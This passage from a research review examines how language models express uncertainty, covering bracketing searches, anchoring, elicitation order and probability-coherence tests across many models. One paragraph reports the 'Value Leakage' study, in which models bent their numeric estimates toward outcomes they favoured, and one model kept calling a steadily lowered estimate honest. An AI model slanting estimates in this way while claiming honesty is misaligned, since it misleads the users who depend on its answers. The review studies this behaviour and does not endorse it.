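That is too strict, because real phrases are not evenly spaced. Suppose a model's nine phrases stood for 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 100%. Even if it always chose the closest phrase and translated it back perfectly, its average error would be 4.5 points. A limited vocabulary could therefore explain almost all of GPT-5.4's 5.0-point error. It cannot account for Claude Haiku 4.5's error, which is more than eight times the 1.8-point minimum for its 14 values.

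Even if a model passes the round trip, people may interpret the words as different probabilities. The models put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% in older studies of people.

### Different formats for the same quantity

Most of these experiments concern statements that are either true or false. The closest evidence for unknown quantities comes from *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and Andreas, 2025), a benchmark in which models estimate 178 statistics about health, companies and jobs, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood.

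Renda and colleagues had GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini describe their uncertainty in three formats: the parameters of a normal, lognormal or beta distribution; five quantiles; or a mean and standard deviation. In all three, the model also chose the type of distribution. The researchers report that the format had no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration.

This is encouraging, but formats with the same average scores can still disagree on individual questions. Testing consistency would require comparing the distributions question by question.

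The prompts also contain ambiguities that could create disagreement by themselves. The format with a mean and standard deviation describes the mean as the "most likely value", which is the mode. One of the prompt's examples is a lognormal distribution for small-business revenue with a mean of $250,000 and a standard deviation of $150,000, which has a median of about $214,000 and a mode of about $158,000. For this distribution, a model that followed the description would give a much lower number than one that followed the label "mean".

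The quantile prompt has a similar problem. Its example of a normal distribution for summer temperature has 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95% quantiles of 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30°C. A normal distribution with the same middle three values would have 5 and 95% quantiles of 21.1 and 30.9°C. A model that copied the even 2°C spacing would contradict the distribution it had named, and the result would depend on how the researcher fitted a curve to the five numbers.

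No published study appears to have compared interval production with interval evaluation on current models, or quantiles with probabilities for bins covering the same quantity. The life-expectancy questions used by Michael and colleagues come closest, but they involve only interval evaluation.

Existing benchmarks could supply the questions for both comparisons. For the second, a tester could use a model's own 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95% quantiles as bin edges and ask in a separate call for the probability of each bin. A consistent model should answer 5, 20, 25, 25, 20 and 5%. Eyting and Schmidt found that bin edges can act as anchors for people, so the tester should also try edges that the model did not choose and check whether its answers still fit the distribution implied by its quantiles.

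## Threshold questions, anchors and question order

Bracketing, which locates a quantile through repeated "above or below" questions, has two weaknesses. Each answer determines the next question, so an early mistake affects all the later questions. Each question also contains a number that may bias the answer towards it.

### Halving the range

To bracket a building's height, the tester starts with a range that almost certainly contains it, such as 0 to 1,000 m, and then proceeds as follows:

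1. Ask whether the height is more likely to be above or below the midpoint, 500 m.
2. Keep the half that the model chose and ask about its midpoint.
3. Repeat until the remaining range is narrow enough, and take its midpoint as the median.
4. Split each side of the median in the same way to find the quartiles, for instance by asking whether 0 to 150 m or 150 to 300 m is more likely.

Suppose the model's belief is normal, with a median of 300 m and a standard deviation of 50 m. If it always picks the more likely side, it answers "below" at 500 m, "above" at 250 m, "below" at 375 m, "below" at 312.5 m and "above" at 281.25 m. These five answers narrow the range to 31 m. The searches for the quartiles should end near 266 and 334 m.

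*A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations* (Kieren, Goldfayn-Frank and Trautmann, 2024) used this procedure, called the exchangeability method, in surveys of 811 people in Britain and 4,018 in the United States. Respondents named the lowest and highest inflation they thought possible, then repeatedly chose the more likely of two ranges until the remaining range was narrower than 1.5 percentage points. Other respondents filled in the bins that the New York Federal Reserve uses, and a third British group filled in bins centred on their own point prediction.

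| | Average implied inflation | Average uncertainty | Correlation with own point prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, halving | 6.2% | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Britain, standard bins | 5.1% | 3.8 | 0.51 |
| Britain, centred bins | 6.3% | 3.1 | 0.85 |
| United States, halving | 4.0% | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| United States, standard bins | 2.8% | 3.4 | 0.20 |

People seemed less than half as uncertain when they chose between ranges (halving) as when they filled in bins. We can't tell from the surveys which figure is closer to what people believed, since halving may make people look too sure and bins may encourage them to spread out their probability. The correlations support halving over the standard bins, but everyone had given a point prediction first, and some respondents may have steered their choices towards it.

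Kieren and colleagues also showed the American respondents the median implied by their own answers and asked whether inflation was about equally likely to be higher or lower than that. Only 60% agreed when the median came from the halving method, and 58% when it came from bins.

Results with experts are mixed too. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites studies in which halving produced more overconfidence than splitting the range into thirds. It also describes a study of four weather forecasters in which the two who used halving were much better calibrated than the two who gave probabilities for fixed ranges.

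Question order matters less than some designers of expert interviews assume. Several protocols ask for the lower and upper bounds before the best guess, in the hope that experts will consider more evidence and avoid anchoring on the guess. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 550 people. The order did not significantly affect the width of the intervals or people's confidence in them. After rescaling to a nominal 80%, the intervals contained the truth 62 to 67% of the time, regardless of order. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when the bounds came first, but only one of nine comparisons was significant.

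Mandel and colleagues dropped every set of answers that was incomplete or contradictory, such as one with a best guess outside the person's bounds. This removed about a quarter of the sets in the first two experiments, so the results provide little evidence about whether order affects how often people contradict themselves.

### What one wrong answer does

Bisection works perfectly if every answer is right. *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (2024) states that the simplest version of its search requires 100% accuracy. A language model may not meet this requirement, because its answers can vary between identical calls.

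Suppose the model's answers follow its probabilities instead of its best guess. It assigns a 16% probability to heights below 250 m, so it answers "below" 16% of the time when asked about 250 m. After a "below" answer, the search permanently discards everything above 250 m, including the true median. The model then answers "above" to nearly every remaining question, and 94% of these failed searches end between 219 and 250 m.

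The same thing can happen at each of the other thresholds. This is where the search stands after the questions at 500, 250, 375 and 312.5 m and one more:

| Remaining range | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| below 250 m | 16% |
| 250–281 m | 17% |
| 281–313 m (contains the median) | 30% |
| 313–344 m | 25% |
| 344–375 m | 6% |
| above 375 m | 6% |

Asking more questions narrows the range but doesn't correct the error. A ten-question search gives a median to within a metre, but that median is more than 50 m off about 23% of the time.

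Mistakes are most common when the threshold is close to the median, but they have little effect there: a wrong answer at 297 m shifts the result by a few metres. The question at 250 m is the main risk because it is close enough to the median for the model to get it wrong fairly often, and far enough away for the mistake to matter.

An error in the median also carries over to the quartiles. If the search for the median ends at 250 m, the model then splits the ranges below and above 250 m. Even if its later answers match its belief exactly, the "quartiles" end up at about 230 and 310 m, which are the 8% and 58% quantiles of that belief. Kieren and colleagues suggest searching for the median more precisely than for the quartiles and letting people answer "equally likely".

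Testers can use stronger remedies with a language model, because they can ask it the same question fifty times in separate conversations, none of which includes the earlier attempts.

Repeating each threshold question and taking the majority answer reduces errors. At 250 m, five calls lower the chance of going the wrong way from 16% to 3%, and eleven calls lower it to about 0.4%.

If the tester fixes the thresholds in advance, for example at every 25 m from 200 to 400 m, a mistaken answer at one threshold can't affect which others the tester asks about.

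Making each call independent prevents a model's earlier answers from affecting its later ones. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model's confidence score rose by 0.21 when its first answer was visible. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) had models build on their previous answers over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on open-ended questions fell from about 87% to 78%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant drift. Because the direction of the effect depends on the model and the task, a tester can't remove it with a standard correction.

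A **monotonicity check** tests whether the share of "above" answers falls as the threshold rises. Small reversals can occur by chance. With 20 calls at each threshold, a model with the belief described here would give more "above" answers at 300 m than at 275 m in about 8% of such tests.

A tester can fit a normal or other cumulative distribution to all the shares. This uses every answer, so no single answer can ruin the result. The fit depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, as it does when a tester converts bins into an interval.

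### Thresholds as anchors

Asking whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, and then asking for an estimate, is also the standard way to produce anchoring in the laboratory. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used this method on eleven models with 60 questions from their SynAnchors dataset. One question asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. Ten of the models answered every question 100 times after a high threshold and 100 times after a low one, while the other model had only 30 runs.

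The anchoring index, which works like Jhang's score, is the difference between the median estimates in the two conditions, divided by the difference between the thresholds. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the estimates in the two conditions differed by a statistically significant amount and the index exceeded 0.4.

| Model | Average index | Questions anchored |
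|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% |

These averages are somewhat too high because Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of each index, which counts an estimate as anchored even if it moved away from the threshold or differed only by chance. The models are also old, though Jhang still found strong anchoring in Qwen3-8B in 2026.

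Numbers unrelated to the question had less effect on most models. Huang and colleagues put sentences such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before 40 other questions, including one about the weight of a pelican. By a different criterion, the numbers anchored GPT-4o on 13% of these questions and Qwen3-235B on 5%.

An anchor affects bracketing differently depending on whether it is the current threshold or an earlier one. Suppose a threshold pulls the median of the model's belief 34% of the way towards the threshold, the average pull for GPT-4o, and leaves the spread unchanged. A threshold of 250 m then moves the median from 300 m to 283 m. The median is still above 250 m, so a model that picks the likelier side gives the same answer as it would without the pull. The current threshold cannot change which side is likelier as long as the pull is less than 100%.

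Anchoring raises the probability of a height below 250 m from 16 to 25%, and it moves every other threshold probability towards 50% in the same way. A normal curve fitted to these percentages would have a standard deviation of 76 m instead of 50 m. Anchoring could therefore make threshold answers look less overprecise than intervals from the same model. The result would resemble the cautious odds that Tversky and Kahneman's participants gave.

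Earlier thresholds distort the answers more than the current one does. If the question about 500 m is still in the conversation and has the same effect, the median moves to 368 m, and the model wrongly answers "above" at 312.5 m. Independent calls remove this error but not the flattening caused by the current threshold.

### Anchors inside the model

Two studies looked for anchoring in the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, rather than in the answers it writes. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Its prompts followed an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Valencia-Clavijo asked about other groups of countries, calculated each model's probability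 for every whole percentage from 0 to 100, and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1.

Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the expected answer by 7.2 points in the median model, an anchoring index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the original human result. The effect varied widely and occasionally reversed in Llama-2-7B. Because there were only five questions, the median reflects these prompts more than it reflects models in general.

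Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used better controls in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the right answer and both anchors. Each question came with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine, which contained either one of the anchors or a string of Xs of the same length. The options were identical in both versions, so only that sentence could cause a difference in the answers.

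The shifts below are fractions of the range covered by the options.

| Model | Shift after low anchor | Shift after high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 |

One question had an answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49 days. A shift of 0.202 on such a question would raise the expected answer by about 7 days.

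Owusu and colleagues then looked for the connections inside each model that produce the effect. They ran the prompt with the Xs, kept the activity in a chosen set of connections, and replaced all other activity with that from the prompt with the anchor. If the model still favored the right answer as strongly as it did without the anchor, the chosen connections accounted for the effect. With the best selection method, small sets recovered most of the difference between the two prompts. Within each model, low and high anchors acted through much the same connections. These were mainly in the middle and later layers in Qwen and in earlier layers in Llama.

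The table suggests that approaching the median from above and from below and averaging the results would only partly cancel the anchoring effect, even though the two directions share a pathway. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the low anchor's effect was nearly three times as large as the high anchor's.

### When following a number is reasonable

A model can be right to move its estimate towards a number it is given. If a surveyor reports a building's height as 400 m, anyone who had guessed 300 m should revise the guess upwards. For a normal belief with standard deviation σ and a measurement whose error has standard deviation s, Bayes' rule moves the estimate a fraction σ²/(σ² + s²) of the way to the measurement. When both are 50 m, the estimate moves halfway. With the same measurement error, someone who knows the height to within about 5 m should move only about 1% of the way, and someone who has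 no idea should adopt the surveyor's figure.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-120b. The model's anchoring index was exactly zero for known facts, but its estimates of invented quantities followed the anchor almost completely. Bose notes that this is as consistent with rational use of the only available signal as with bias. The zero index for known facts also agrees with Jhang's near-zero score for the same model on factual questions.

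The formula suggests that less certain models should be easier to move, and there is some evidence for this. According to Owusu and colleagues, an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when accurate. Under Bayes' rule, this pattern is appropriate when the anchor is informative, but even a very uncertain model should not move toward the output of a slot machine.

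In a real conversation, a user who asks whether a tower is taller than 400 m probably has a reason for choosing 400, so the question is weak evidence that the height is near that. The midpoints in a bracketing search carry no such information, but the model has no information about how they were chosen unless the prompt includes it. A tester should state in the prompt that a mechanical procedure chose the threshold, and check whether this changes the answers.

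Jhang made this comparison in the anchoring experiment by presenting the same numbers in other prompts as figures from a "reliable reference source" instead of random ones. The difference between the two anchoring scores measures whether the stated source affects a model's answers. A small difference isn't necessarily a fault, because the "reliable" numbers were just as wrong, and a model that can answer correctly without an anchor could reasonably give the same answer in both cases.

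A threshold can also affect a model's answer when consequences depend on which side of it the answer falls. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median answer when the prompt didn't mention donations, so a model that ignored the donations would land on each side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good cause's side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

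Anchoring cannot explain this, because Betley and colleagues used each threshold in both directions, and the same number raised or lowered estimates depending on which side of it helped the good cause. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 gradually lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million while still calling it honest. Bracketing could cause a milder form of the same problem when a quantity has an obviously good and bad side, such as deaths in an epidemic. The experiment doesn't test that, since its bets attached explicit consequences to the answer.

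### Answering separately or all at once

Independent calls are the obvious way to prevent anchoring on earlier thresholds, but they can also have other effects. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) compared separate and joint elicitation on the same data. The model received a few points from an unknown curve and predicted the curve's height at other positions. Models are often used this way to search for good designs or settings when each new measurement is expensive.

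In the main comparison, six models were given two points on a curve and told that it was bell-shaped or S-shaped, depending on the task. Each condition was repeated 50 times with randomness switched on. Some prompts also included a warning that many curves could fit so few points, and a control version included an irrelevant warning about describing food.

GPT-4o answered for each position in a separate call, without seeing its other answers, yet its predictions fell along smooth curves. Something consistent across calls must have guided them, even if only a default curve shape. The warning about missing information spread the predictions out where the data constrained them less, while the warning about food changed little.

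When the model answered every position in one response, each value depended on the ones before it. The predictions within a response were more consistent with each other but fitted the original two points less well, and more of them could not lie on any curve of the stated type. The warning also had less effect. Lei and Cooper attribute the poorer fit to errors that build up as the model continues from its own earlier values.

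They also checked whether the models were more uncertain at positions where the curves consistent with the data differed more. They calculated this spread for every position, then ranked the positions by spread and by the model's uncertainty. Without a warning, the two rankings were often weakly or even negatively correlated. The warning improved the match in separate calls, but much less in joint answers.

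The difference affected decisions. When GPT-4o's predictions guided a search for the lowest point of a standard test function, the search found lower points with separate calls than with joint answers. Separate calls also gave better results for much of a second search, in which Qwen3.5-397B's predictions were used to choose settings for a prediction program. Each condition had only ten runs.

Part of the gap may come from the response format, because the model returned a bare number in separate calls but had to return a list in a strict machine-readable format for joint answers. None of the models reasoned before answering, and reasoning might reduce the errors that build up in a list.

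Separate calls also have a drawback, because they show the uncertainty about each quantity but not how the uncertainties are related. If a model has a standard deviation of 50 m for each of two towers' heights, the standard deviation of their combined height is 71 m if the errors are uncorrelated and 100 m if they are perfectly correlated. Answers from separate calls are independent by construction, so they cannot show which case describes the model's uncertainty. A tester who needs to know this has to ask about the combined height directly.

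### The order of evidence and questions

A coherent judge's final belief should not depend on the order in which it reads a fixed set of measurements. Lei and Cooper tested this by revealing points on a curve one at a time. Some runs began with the most informative points and others with the least informative, but all ended with the same set. A Gaussian process, a conventional statistical model, finished in the same state every time, but the language models' final predictions and confidence could vary with the order.

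Confidence fell after the first few points and then recovered, and it reached its low earlier when the informative points came first. Because new points can only shrink the set of curves that fit, Lei and Cooper treat the dip as the model revising its beliefs, not as a reflection of the evidence alone.

The dip is weaker evidence of incoherence than the different endings, because a coherent judge can become less certain after learning something. Someone who is 90% sure that a curve is a straight line, and then sees a point well off the line, can rule out some curves but has good reason to be less sure of the next value. A coherent judge should, however, reach the same final beliefs from the same points in any order, unless the order itself carries information.

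People's answers to survey questions also depend on order. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about him after Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. But the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Researchers have found a similar match across 72 data sets.

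In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) tried to test whether a language model follows this rule. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered one yes-or-no question and then a second, with its first answer still in the conversation. Kang used the token probabilities of the two possible answers and swapped the labels that stood for "yes" and "no" to check for label effects.

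The test mostly failed because, for 17 of the 18 pairs of questions, the probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that there was hardly a distribution to analyse. When the model played a survey respondent, the same was true of 7 out of 8 pairs. Some answers flipped completely when the order changed, and swapping the labels altered several of the results. This was a pilot with one small model, so it doesn't establish how often order matters in larger ones.

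Extreme answers of this kind would change how bracketing fails. A model that says "above" at 250 m on every call avoids the error that bracketing makes when a model's answers follow its probabilities. But the share of "above" answers would then drop from 100% to 0% at the median, and a curve fitted to those shares would show almost no uncertainty, however uncertain the model really was. Repeated yes-or-no answers can locate the median of such a model but not its spread, which the tester has to measure by comparing ranges, as Kieren and colleagues did, or by asking for percentages.

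### Comparing bracketing with stated quantiles

No published study seems to have run a full bracketing search on language models and compared the results with quantiles the same models stated directly. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes the closest technique, which searches for a hidden score instead of an unknown quantity. Some providers let users add a number to the score of one possible answer. A tester can repeatedly halve the range of added numbers to find the amount that changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes", and so work out its original preference without seeing any probabilities.

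A simple first test would need only two calls per question. The tester asks for the median and then, in a new call, whether the quantity is more likely to be above or below that number. Over 100 quantities, the model should answer "above" about half the time, give or take 5 percentage points, even if its answers never vary between calls. The same check works for a stated 25% quantile if the tester asks whether the value is more likely to be below that quantile or between it and the stated median.

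A full study could use quantities from an existing benchmark and give each model four versions of the task, with at least 20 repetitions of each:

| Version | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Five quantiles in one response | the stated distribution |
| Bracketing, with a new call for each question | disagreement with the stated quantiles |
| Bracketing in one conversation | the effect of earlier thresholds and answers |
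| Fixed thresholds in random order, in new calls | errors caused by the search itself |

Half the calls should offer "below" before "above", because of the label effects Kang found. The prompts should also use several wordings, so that the tester can measure noise from rewording as well as from sampling.

Changing the starting range would help separate the possible causes of a gap. A range of 0 to 2,000 m is unsuitable because its second question is about 500 m, and the search then continues as it would from 0 to 1,000 m. A range of 0 to 900 m gives new thresholds of 450, 225 and 337.5 m. If wrong answers are trapping the search, the failed results should cluster just below 250 m with the 0 to 1,000 m range and just below 225 m with the 0 to 900 m range. Anchoring on earlier thresholds would instead shift the results in the single conversation but not those from independent calls.

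## Tests of whether related probabilities fit together

A tester can also use a single response format, usually percentages, and check whether the answers about logically connected events are coherent. This affects agreement between formats because percentages that contradict each other fit no single probability distribution that the model's intervals and bins could match.

### Three rules

The simplest rule is that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1. A model that gives 16% for "taller than 350 m" should give 84% for "350 m or less". If it gives 90% instead, the two sum to 106%.

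Another rule connects the probabilities of two events: P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). Suppose a model gives a random day in England a 50% chance of being rainy, a 40% chance of being cold and a 20% chance of being both. Its probability for "rainy or cold" should then be 70%, which is 50 plus 40 minus the 20 that would otherwise be counted twice. If its estimate is 80%, the two sides of the equation differ by 10 points.

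The law of total probability gives the probability of X as a weighted average over the possible states z of something unknown: P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z), where P(X | z) is the probability of X if z holds. In one of Potash's problems, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them has a 25.8% chance of being careful and is otherwise careless. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that paper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%.

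### A pull towards one half

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. The study combined the models' answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). When people judge the probabilities, sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms average about zero. Sums with one extra added term average above zero, and those with two extra average about twice as far above it. All four models showed the same pattern, though the larger ones deviated less.

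Zhu and Griffiths also asked the models each question five times with randomness on. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0 or 100%.

The Bayesian sampler, a theory of human judgment from 2020, predicts both patterns. As in the naive sampling model, the judge calls a few cases to mind, but then adjusts the sample proportion. If the event occurs in x of N cases, the judge adds β imaginary cases in which it occurs and β in which it does not, and answers (x + β)/(N + 2β).

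If the judge's underlying probability is θ, x averages Nθ, so the average answer is (1 − 2d)θ + d, where d = β/(N + 2β). With N = 8 and β = 1, d is 0.1 and the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. An underlying probability of 20% then gives an average answer of 26%, 70% gives 66%, and 50% stays at 50%.

In a sum that should equal zero, the θ terms cancel, and each probability leaves behind a d with its own sign. The total is therefore d times the number of extra plus signs. This is what happens to the weather and textile examples when d is 0.1:

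| Rule | Underlying beliefs (%) | Average answers (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold + not cold = 100 | 40 + 60 | 42 + 58 | 0 |
| rainy + cold = both + either | 50 + 40 = 20 + 70 | 50 + 42 = 26 + 66 | 0 |
| rainy + (cold but not rainy) = either | 50 + 20 = 70 | 50 + 26 against 66 | 10 |
| (only rainy) + (only cold) + both = either | 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 | 34 + 26 + 26 against 66 | 20 |
| law of total probability (textile plant) | 30.7 = 30.7 | 34.6 against 33.5 | about 1 |

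Suppose a model's probability estimates are all pulled a fifth of the way toward 50%. Its estimates for an event and its complement would still total 100%, because the pull raises one as much as it lowers the other. But its estimates for three options, exactly one of which is true, would total 110%, and for four they would total 120%. A tester who checks only complements could miss the pull.

Sampling produces the variance pattern. The count x has variance Nθ(1 − θ), so the answer has variance Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)². In the example, the answer's standard deviation is 14 points when θ is 50%, 8 points when it is 10%, and zero when the event is certain or impossible.

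A uniform pull toward 50% preserves the order of probabilities, so it cannot by itself make "A and B" seem likelier than A on average. The Bayesian sampler explains this error by assuming that people call fewer cases to mind for compound events. If A has an underlying probability of 5% and a person considers eight cases, their average estimate is 14%. If "A and B" has an underlying probability of 2% and they consider only three cases, their average estimate is 21%.

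The evidence that answers are pulled toward 50% is stronger than the evidence for what causes the pull. A judge who answers 50% to everything would fail the same sum tests. A rival theory, in which people misread each remembered case with probability e, predicts an average answer of (1 − 2e)θ + e for an underlying probability θ, which is the same straight line that the Bayesian sampler predicts. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't separate the two theories. They prefer the sampler because training a language model to predict the next word can be described as a form of Bayesian inference, but their derivation assumes that the model truthfully reports its underlying probability.

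### GPT-5 and people

Much of this pattern is missing from GPT-5's answers. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reused a study in which Americans judged who would win various states in the 2020 presidential election. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time in the role of one participant, with that person's age, gender, education and home state.

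| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 100%, Trump wins + Biden wins a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average distance from 100%, four possible outcomes in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |
| "A and B" rated likelier than A or than B | 58.5% of judgments | 18.8% |
| "A or B" rated less likely than A or than B | 57.5% of judgments | 18.7% |

People's answers about the four outcomes are too incoherent for even the Bayesian sampler to account for. Under that model, a judge who recalled no cases would answer 50% four times, for a total of 200%. That is 100 points too high, and people's totals are off by more. GPT-5's totals are so close to 100% that they leave almost no room for a pull toward 50%.

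However, GPT-5's near-perfect totals may come from arithmetic. The model's context included its last seven questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When it gave Biden's chance in Ohio after giving Trump's, the earlier number was still in its context. The single-state answers were no longer there for most of the compound questions, and GPT-5 did make errors on those.

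GPT-5's two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.97 across simulated participants, compared with 0.03 in people. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign that a single mechanism produces both. The correlation could also come from the questions, because each simulated participant answered about one of two sets of states, and the set strongly affected both error rates. A version about the 2028 election produced even fewer errors, so knowledge of the 2020 result does not explain the low rates.

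### Direct answers against answers assembled from parts

Potash tested whether the probabilities given by seven frontier models follow the law of total probability. The test was motivated by the research organisation LawZero's proposal for a safer AI system. That system would sometimes answer a question directly and sometimes average over possible explanations, and the two methods should give the same answer.

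Potash's problems include ones about newspapers with track records, inspection logs for faulty pumps, and chains of claims about invented people and companies. Some problems give every probability as a number, while others use words such as "usually". Potash asks the model for P(X) directly, for the probability of each hidden state, and for the probability of X given each state. Each question is a separate call, so a problem with two hidden states takes five calls. Potash then multiplies each state's probability by the probability of X given that state, adds the products, and compares the sum with the direct answer.

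The gap is measured in log-odds, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as moving from 33% to 50%. For the textile plant, a direct answer of 35% and an assembled answer of 30.7% would differ by about 0.2.

Asking the same question in Potash's three wordings makes it possible to distinguish noise caused by rewording from judgments that really conflict. If the gaps for one problem are 0.6, 0 and −0.6, they average zero and so are no evidence of a lasting contradiction. A gap of 0.4 for all three wordings would be a contradiction that persists despite rewording.

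If rewording noise has variance σ², averaging the gaps from three wordings still leaves noise with variance σ²/3. Potash therefore calculates persistent incoherence by squaring each problem's average gap, taking the mean over all problems, subtracting σ²/3 and taking the square root. For GLM 5.3, σ is 0.53, so a perfectly coherent model with the same noise would have average gaps of about 0.31. GLM 5.3's average gaps were about 0.32.

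| Model | Average gap | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
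| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The first two columns of numbers are not directly comparable. The average gap weights errors in proportion to their size, while persistent incoherence squares them, which gives a few large contradictions much more weight. DeepSeek has a median gap of only 0.013 but is consistently far off on a few problems.

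GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

Most of the persistent incoherence varied from problem to problem, so a fixed correction would not remove it. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers were slightly higher on average than their assembled ones, while Gemini's were slightly lower.

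All seven models had gaps close to zero on simple problems that stated every number. Describing problems in words did not by itself cause most models much trouble. Gemini's average gap was 0.08 and Haiku's was 0.11 on problems about pump faults described in words, but their average gaps reached 0.64 and 0.80 on chains of claims described in words.

Some gaps come from misreading a question. One problem gave a table of 300 batteries and asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if charged slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the exact rate among the batteries that had been charged slowly. Most of those came from the better production line, which raised the rate. DeepSeek answered every question about the parts correctly, and combining those answers gave the true figure of 60.5%.

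Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though they differ from the others in many ways. Across problems, three models showed weak correlations between reasoning length and gap size, in different directions, but hard problems can produce both longer reasoning and larger gaps. Comparing three wordings of the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. In that comparison, each model's correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13, with an interval that included zero.

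Potash's test is insensitive to some distortions. The pull towards one half that makes three exclusive options total 110% produces a gap of less than 0.05 log-odds on the textile problem. Potash also checked that the probabilities of the hidden states summed to 1, and the typical error was at most 2 points for every model. But most problems had two hidden states, and pulling both probabilities towards one half leaves their total unchanged.

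### Why larger gaps go with larger errors

Every problem has a correct answer, so Potash could also measure accuracy. Within each model, direct answers tended to have larger errors when the gap was larger, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for gaps above 0.5 as for gaps of 0.1 or less.

Part of the link between incoherence and inaccuracy follows from arithmetic. If the direct answer misses the truth by a and the assembled answer misses it by b, the gap between them is a − b, so a gap of 1 requires errors whose sizes add up to at least 1. Even if a and b were independent and followed the same bell curve, the sizes of the gap and of a would have an ordinary correlation of about 0.46. The correlations that Potash found therefore don't prove that incoherence and inaccuracy have a common cause.

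The gap is still useful as a warning, since researchers can measure it without knowing the correct answer, and a large gap shows that something is wrong. But a small gap doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate, because a model that misreads the evidence in the same way every time has no gap.

A gap between the direct and assembled answers also does not show which one is wrong. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the assembled answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all problems, the assembled answer was closer 39 to 49% of the time, depending on the model, so replacing direct answers with assembled ones would be a poor general fix.

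### Forecasts as prices

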